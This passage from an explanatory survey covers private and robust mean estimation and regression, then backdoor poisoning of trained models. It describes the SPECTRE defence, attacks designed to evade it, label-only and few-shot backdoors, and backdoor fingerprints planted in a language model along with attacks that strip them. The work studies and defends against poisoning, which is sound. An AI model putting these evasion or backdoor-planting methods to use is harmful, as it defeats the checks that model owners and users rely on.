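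HPTR never computes a high-dimensional average. For each direction $v$, it projects the records onto a line, drops a small share from each end and computes the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of the rest. It then scores any candidate mean $\hat\mu$ by its worst disagreement with these trimmed means:

$$D(\hat\mu) = \max_{v} \frac{\langle v, \hat\mu\rangle - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Trimming lowers the sensitivity because it limits how far from the centre a remaining record can be. In a Gaussian dataset, the highest 1% of points average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. At least one of them must be no higher than 2.7, and the points that survive trimming all lie below it. By symmetry, they also lie above −2.7, so replacing one of $n$ records can move the trimmed mean by only about 5/$n$. If records can be at distance 100 from the centre, replacing one can move the full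 mean by 200/$n$. In general, trimming reduces the sensitivity from order $\sqrt{d}/n$ to order $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor in α.

HPTR chooses its answer with the exponential mechanism, a standard private method that picks a candidate at random but strongly favours good scores. HPTR considers only candidates whose score $D(\hat\mu)$ is below a set limit, and samples from them with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon D(\hat\mu)/(4\Delta)}$, where Δ is the score's sensitivity. A smaller Δ concentrates the choice more tightly around the best candidate.

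The low sensitivity holds only for resilient datasets, but privacy must hold for every dataset. Liu, Kong and Oh use the hypothesis-testing view of privacy from the earlier work on composition, in which an observer should be unable to tell any dataset from its neighbour. HPTR therefore tests the data first, an idea from Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei's 2009 work. It counts how many records would have to change before the exponential mechanism stopped being private, adds noise to that count and returns nothing if the result is too small. At ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-10}$, the noisy count must reach about 47. A resilient dataset passes because changing a few dozen records is light corruption, which barely changes trimmed statistics. This insensitivity also makes HPTR robust to poisoning without further changes to the algorithm.

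The method also works for linear regression, covariance estimation and finding the direction of largest variance. For sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, it was the first to match the known lower bound for private mean estimation, up to logarithmic factors. But it is not computationally efficient, because the test searches over possible changes to the dataset and the scoring searches over all directions. Liu, Kong and Oh chose to ignore running time so they could find out how much data is needed for privacy.

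### Turning robust methods into private ones

HPTR needs a new score and a new analysis for each problem. A general recipe for making any robust method private would avoid this work, but *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) identifies two important differences between robustness and privacy. Robustness guarantees make sense only for data from a well-behaved distribution, and a private method must also be insensitive to changes in ordinary records.

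*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently found the same way to turn a robust method into a private one. Both score each candidate answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust method to return it, or something close to it. Changing one record changes that count by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1 for any method and any dataset. The exponential mechanism then picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \times \text{count}}$, though Asi and colleagues use ε/2 in place of ε.

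Moving the median of 10,000 readings to the 60th percentile requires changing 1,000 of them, so at ε = 0.1 that answer has a weight of $e^{-100}$ relative to the true median. A few changes can't move a robust estimate far, so distant answers always have tiny weights. In high dimensions there are many more distant answers than close ones, so the close ones need more data to outweigh them. For Gaussian means, this adds about $d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ records, in line with the lower bound.

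Asi and colleagues showed that for one-dimensional problems, the best private error matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the best robust error when an adversary controls about $1/\varepsilon$ records. In $d$ dimensions, their argument leaves a gap of up to a factor of $d$. Their version can be very slow even if the robust method is fast, because it has to count the necessary changes.

Hopkins and colleagues got around this for robust methods based on sum-of-squares, and in doing so removed PRIME's $d^{3/2}$ cost. Their polynomial-time algorithm needs about

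$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2} + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

records, or 110 million in the example instead of PRIME's 1.1 billion. It covers sub-Gaussian data with a known covariance, which is the setting in which PRIME had left the question open, and like PRIME it needs no prior bound on the mean. They did not extend the result to data whose covariance is merely bounded. An efficient algorithm with the same guarantees there would improve on the best robust methods even without privacy, and those have resisted serious attempts at improvement.

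Privacy can also imply robustness, which qualifies the warning at the start of this section. If a private method with δ = 0 fails with probability β on clean data, it fails with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$ after an adversary changes $k$ records. With 1,000 fake records and ε = 0.1, that factor is $e^{100}$, so a method stays reliable if its failure rate on clean data is far below $e^{-100}$. Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins used this in 2022 to show that private methods with extremely small failure rates can withstand corruption of a constant fraction of the data. But according to Hopkins and colleagues, most of the efficient private estimators at the time had higher failure rates, so the warning still applied to the methods people could run. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both implications, one to build private algorithms and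 the other to show that some are computationally hard to improve.

The relationship between privacy and robustness is still not fully understood. In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) noted that standard robustness guarantees limit how far an estimate is from the truth, while privacy depends on how far the estimate moves when the data changes. For the median of 10,000 Gaussian readings, the standard guarantee allows one fake reading to move the estimate by about 0.01 standard deviations, ignoring constants, but the actual movement is about 0.0001. They also proved that, in high dimension $d$, an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ samples can move any estimator of a Gaussian mean with the best possible accuracy by at least order $\alpha + \sqrt{\alpha d/n}$.

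Practical tools lag behind the theory. In *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation*, Ramsay (2026) noted that many private and robust estimators are computationally heavy or rely on sophisticated sum-of-squares methods, and proposed a simpler one called the balloon mean. It repeatedly clips the data to a ball that holds most of the points, then recentres the ball on a noisy average. In simulations, it often beat other private estimators on contaminated data. However, it would not stop the attack described earlier. In that example, a ball that holds most of the genuine records has a radius of about 100, so the fakes would fit inside it and still move the mean by about 1.

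### Private regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome from $d$ inputs. The usual method, least squares, has unbounded sensitivity, so one record can greatly change the fitted formula if its outcome is far from the prediction (a large residual) or its inputs are unusual (high leverage). Earlier efficient private methods either needed about $d^{3/2}$ records or did badly when the data had a large condition number, κ, which is the ratio of the variance in the direction where the data varies most to the variance in the direction where it varies least.

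*Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (2024), by Brown, Hayase, Kong, Xiyang Liu, Oh and others, presents an efficient method that avoids both problems. The algorithm gives less weight to records with high leverage or large residuals, and changing one record changes the weights only slightly. Like HPTR, it then tests privately whether the data is close enough to being free of outliers. If so, it fits least squares to the weighted data and adds noise, with more in directions where the data is less informative. On data without outliers, the result is the ordinary least-squares answer plus noise.

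The table shows how many records each method needs to reach an error of ξ, ignoring constants and most logarithms. It follows a comparison in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* by Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025). The 2023 method is by Liu, Jain, Kong, Oh and Suggala.

| Method | Records needed | Efficient? | Withstands corrupted inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR | $d/\xi^2 + (d+\log(1/\delta))/(\xi\varepsilon)$ | No | Yes |
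| 2023 method | $d/\xi^2 + \sqrt{\kappa}\,d\log(1/\delta)/(\xi\varepsilon)$ | Yes | No, only corrupted outcomes |
| Brown and colleagues | $d/\xi^2 + d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}/(\xi\varepsilon) + d\log^2(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | $d^2/\xi^2 + d/(\xi\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | Yes | Yes |

Brown and colleagues describe their algorithm as practical, and for moderate privacy levels it takes little longer than ordinary least squares. But the constants in the published version are very large. The variance of the added noise includes a factor of $e^{432k^2L}$, where $L$ is the leverage limit and $k$ is 187 at ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-6}$. The limit must be at least $d/n$ for the data to pass, so with ten inputs ($d = 10$), keeping that factor below $e$ requires about 150 million records. A tighter proof might reduce that number.

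Anderson and colleagues extended the sum-of-squares recipe to produce an algorithm that is efficient, private and fully robust, but the number of records it needs grows with $d^2$. With 100 inputs and a target error of 0.1, the leading term is a million records, compared with 10,000 for the other methods. There is good evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this growth. Even without privacy, a broad class of them, which use the data only through averages, need about $d^2$ records to withstand corrupted inputs.

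## Detecting, planting and using backdoors in trained models

Robust estimators can pick out fake records in a table of measurements, but they work poorly on raw photographs, because a backdoor trigger may be a single pixel and ordinary photographs differ from one another by far more than that. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that training a network on the poisoned data makes the trigger easier to detect. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's chosen label, so the network learns to amplify it. The hidden-layer representations of poisoned images therefore shift away from those of clean ones, and the direction of this shift is called the attack's spectral signature.

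Their defence runs one round of the standard robust filter on each class's representations, removing a fixed number of examples instead of using a random cutoff, and then retrains the network. They proved that this method can separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least $6\sigma^2/\alpha$, where α is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction. With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, α is 4.8% and the proof requires the means to be about 11σ apart.

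That condition is hard to meet when clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and the poisoned images are 8 units from the clean mean along B. At eight standard deviations out, they would be easy to spot along B. But they raise the variance along B only from 1 to about 3.9, while the variance along A is about 95. The defence therefore checks for outliers along A, where the poisoned images are near the middle, and removes unusual clean images instead.

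### How SPECTRE works

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, solved this problem by measuring distances relative to how much the clean data varies in each direction. Their defence has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its representation of every image.
2. Within a class, keep only the $k$ directions in which the representations vary most.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust filter.
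4. Whiten the data, so that the clean images have equal variance in every direction.
5. Score each image by its distance from the clean mean, with extra weight on directions that still have high variance.
6. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisoned images, and retrain.

In the example, whitening divides distances along A by 10 and leaves distances along B unchanged. The variance along B is now the largest, so the poisoned images stand out. This works only if the covariance estimate is robust. Whitening with the covariance of all 5,250 images would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, so B would no longer stand out, and the poisoned images would be only about four standard deviations from the mean.

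The second step is necessary because each representation in their tests had 4,096 numbers. A reliable robust estimate of the covariance needs on the order of $d^2/\alpha^2$ images, and $d^2$ alone is nearly 17 million when $d$ is 4,096. If $k$ is too small, the directions kept may not include the signature. If it is too large, they include some in which the clean data has heavy tails, which makes the robust estimate less accurate. SPECTRE tries many values of $k$ and keeps the one that produces the highest average outlier score. Hayase and colleagues also tried choosing the directions with the robust principal component method from Kong's earlier work on meta-learning, but this did not improve the results.

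The score for an image with whitened representation $\tilde h_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is its largest variance in any direction. At β = 0, every direction counts equally. As β grows, the score depends more and more on the single direction with the most variance. SPECTRE uses β = 4, which gives that direction $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1. Both extremes can fail. Using only the top direction left 118 of 500 poisoned images in one test, and weighting all directions equally left 22 of 62 in another. With β = 4, SPECTRE left 0 and 5.

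### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. In the main tests, the attacker changed one pixel in some pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". The attack succeeded if the trained model classified a new picture of a truck with the same pixel change as a deer.

| Poisoned images | Success with no defence | Removed by the 2018 defence | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
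|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the 2018 defence made things worse by discarding nearly 190 genuine deer images and none of the poisoned ones. SPECTRE also discards some genuine images, because it always removes more than the estimated number of poisoned images, but accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%.

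An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, supported the reasoning about whitening. Of the 125 poisoned images, the method removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening (the main results list 122).

SPECTRE was less reliable for some other pairs of classes. In one test, the attacker labelled 125 pictures of dogs as cats, each marked with one of three trigger pixels. SPECTRE removed only one of these pictures, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 53% with no defence. Hayase and colleagues suspected that the network had already merged the two groups before the layer they examined. They trained only one model per poisoned dataset, so small differences between results mean little.

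SPECTRE requires access to the training data and an estimate of how much of it is poisoned, but unlike many defences, it does not require a set of images known to be clean. Overestimating the amount of poison mostly means losing some clean images, but underestimating it can let an attack succeed. A defender who expected 125 poisoned images when there were 250 would remove at most 188 and leave at least 62, enough for the one-pixel attack to succeed a third of the time.

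### Tests by other researchers

SPECTRE also assumes that poisoned and clean images separate in the network's representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who can alter a small part of the training data, but cannot interfere with training, could prevent this separation. They first confirmed that SPECTRE works well against six published attacks on CIFAR-10, removing 96–100% of the poisoned images and only 0.2% of the clean ones.

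They then designed two attacks that push the network to use an image's ordinary content along with the trigger, which keeps the poisoned images mixed in with the clean ones. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poisoned images in one attack and none in the other. After retraining, the attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% without a defence.

These attacks work only on a modest scale, and they became much easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 poisoned images. Qi and colleagues could also still find some difference between the two groups by using their knowledge of the poison, so a better detector might find it too. But any such detector would need its own assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined problem without some assumption about the data or the attack.

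SPECTRE also did badly when tested in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), by Liu, Li and colleagues, a team based mainly at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a tiny synthetic one, such as 100 images in place of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The team assumed that the company performing the compression is malicious. Across sixteen combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, SPECTRE's accuracy at telling poisoned images from clean ones ranged from 20% to 100%, and was 50% or lower in eight of them.

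This is weaker evidence against SPECTRE than the adaptive attacks are. The researchers poisoned half the images in the target class, and no robust estimator can identify the genuine half without further information. A distilled class also has only about ten images, far too few to estimate a covariance. The result still means that a buyer of distilled data can't rely on SPECTRE to check it.

### Backdoors in federated learning

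A federated server receives only updates from users' devices, so it can't run SPECTRE on individual images. Training also often continues for as long as the product exists. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues, including Fanti and Oh (2022), found that filters that work well in any single round fail over long training, because the few malicious updates they miss each round let the backdoor build up. With only 3% of devices malicious, every existing defence they tried on handwritten digits had failed by 12,000 rounds. SPECTRE, which they applied to each device's average representation, was the last to fail.

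Stopping training early can help, because a network learns a rare backdoor more slowly than its main task. With 3% malicious devices, the model reached 99% accuracy on digits while the attack still succeeded no more than 1% of the time. But with 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. Wang and colleagues therefore combined early stopping with filtering, which lowers the malicious share.

Their method, shadow learning, trains two models. The main model learns from every device and may well acquire the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from devices that pass the SPECTRE filter, and its training stops early. The system uses the main model's prediction unless it is the label that the attacker is targeting, in which case it uses the shadow model's prediction. The server trains a new shadow model from scratch when the data changes.

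The table shows how often the attack succeeded after long training.

| Malicious devices | Digits, SPECTRE alone | Digits, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE alone | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99% | 0.7% | 76% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 99% | 1.0% | 88% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 100% | 3.1% | 89% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 100% | 5.0% | 91% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues also gave the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE's approach, including for ordinary training. They assumed that clean and poisoned representations follow two Gaussian distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$. After whitening by the clean covariance $\Sigma_c$, the poisoned group's variance is at most ξ in any direction, with ξ below 1. For any whole number $m$, if there is enough data, α is small enough and

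$$\lVert \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(\mu_p - \mu_c)\rVert \;\ge\; c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha) + \xi},$$

then with probability at least 90% the filter reduces the poisoned share from α to at most a constant times $\alpha^m$. With α = 10% and $m$ = 3, that would be 0.1% times the constant.

When the poison is rare, this condition is much easier to meet than the 2018 one. At α = 1%, the 2018 condition requires a gap of about 24σ, where σ depends on the most variable direction. The new one requires a gap of a little over 2 times the constant $c_m$, relative to the clean variation in the gap's own direction. But it also needs the Gaussian assumption and on the order of $d^2/\alpha^3$ devices in a round. Even with 32 dimensions and α = 15%, that is about 300,000 devices before constants, while the experiments used 50. The theorem therefore explains why the filter can work but doesn't guarantee the results in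 the table.

A second result is that early stopping prevents the backdoor in a simple two-layer network, trained on data that falls into tidy clusters, if at most $1/(4(L-1))$ of the data is poisoned, where $L$ is the number of classes. For ten classes that is 2.8%, close to the 3% at which early stopping worked on digits.

The defence weakens privacy because the server must see each device's average representation for the targeted class. This rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that would show the server only the total. If each device instead sends one average over all its images, the server learns less, but the defence works poorly when users have different kinds of data. On handwritten digits grouped by writer, the attack succeeded 57–74% of the time against this version, compared with 3–11% against the standard one. Adding a little noise to what devices send kept accuracy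 above 99% and slightly weakened the attack, but Wang and colleagues reported only the amount of noise, not a value of ε.

### Few examples, or only labels

Members of the group have also studied attacks, partly to learn what defences must withstand. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022), Hayase and Oh considered an attacker who can add only a handful of training examples but can design each one. They predicted the effect of each example with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of how a wide network learns. In one setting, their attack reached 90% success with a tenth as many poisoned images as a standard attack.

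Defenders therefore can't judge the danger from the number of poisoned examples alone. When Hayase and colleagues planted 15 images with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed none of them. That did no harm, because the ordinary attack almost never works with so few. But with better-designed examples, the few that a filter misses could be enough to create a backdoor.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, studied an attacker who can change the training labels but not the images. The hospital hub, for example, might collect its own scans but pay outside workers to label them. Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels planted a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time, although no training image contained the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, which a user might not notice.

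The choice of images mattered far more than the number of wrong labels. Mislabelling 1,000 randomly chosen images from the same class gave a success rate of only 16%. The methods for handling random label noise would not be enough here, because a confusion matrix does not show which images are mislabelled.

The attack had only a 21% success rate when the trigger was three altered pixels and the attacker changed 1,000 labels. It works best when the attacker knows most of the training images. With 1,000 changed labels, the success rate fell to 63% when the attacker knew 40% of the images and to 16% when the attacker knew 20%.

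Jha and colleagues found a similar danger in knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a "student" model on clean images labelled by someone else's "teacher" model. Many researchers had regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors. An ordinary backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher worked only 0.2% of the time in the student. But when Jha and colleagues designed the teacher's labels to plant a backdoor in the student, it worked up to 98.7% of the time.

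They found SPECTRE "quite effective" against label-only attacks and recommended it even to people who trust their images. Their claim that stronger attacks, which also alter images, fail against SPECTRE is too optimistic, given the two attacks Qi and colleagues had already published. SPECTRE is still worth running, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Backdoors as ownership marks

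A company that releases a language model's weights can use a backdoor to check whether a service is running a copy in breach of the licence, even if the company can only send the service questions. Before release, it trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret prompts, called fingerprints, and later it tries those prompts on the suspect service. If an unrelated model had a 5% chance of matching each of ten answers, independently of the others, it would match all ten about once in 10 trillion tries.

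Each check uses up some fingerprints, because the service's operator sees the prompts and can block them later, so owners need a large supply. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase, Viswanath, Oh and others stored 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. This was about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could store, and it did not noticeably reduce the model's performance on standard tests. That many fingerprints would allow more than 2,400 checks at ten prompts each. The fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further for their own purposes.

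Later in 2025, Nasery, Viswanath, Oh and others examined whether fingerprints survive an operator who tries to remove or hide them, which is harder than surviving ordinary use. Their attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* completely evaded detection for ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful to customers. A match is still good evidence that a service is running the owner's model, but the absence of a match means little if the operator has tried to evade detection.
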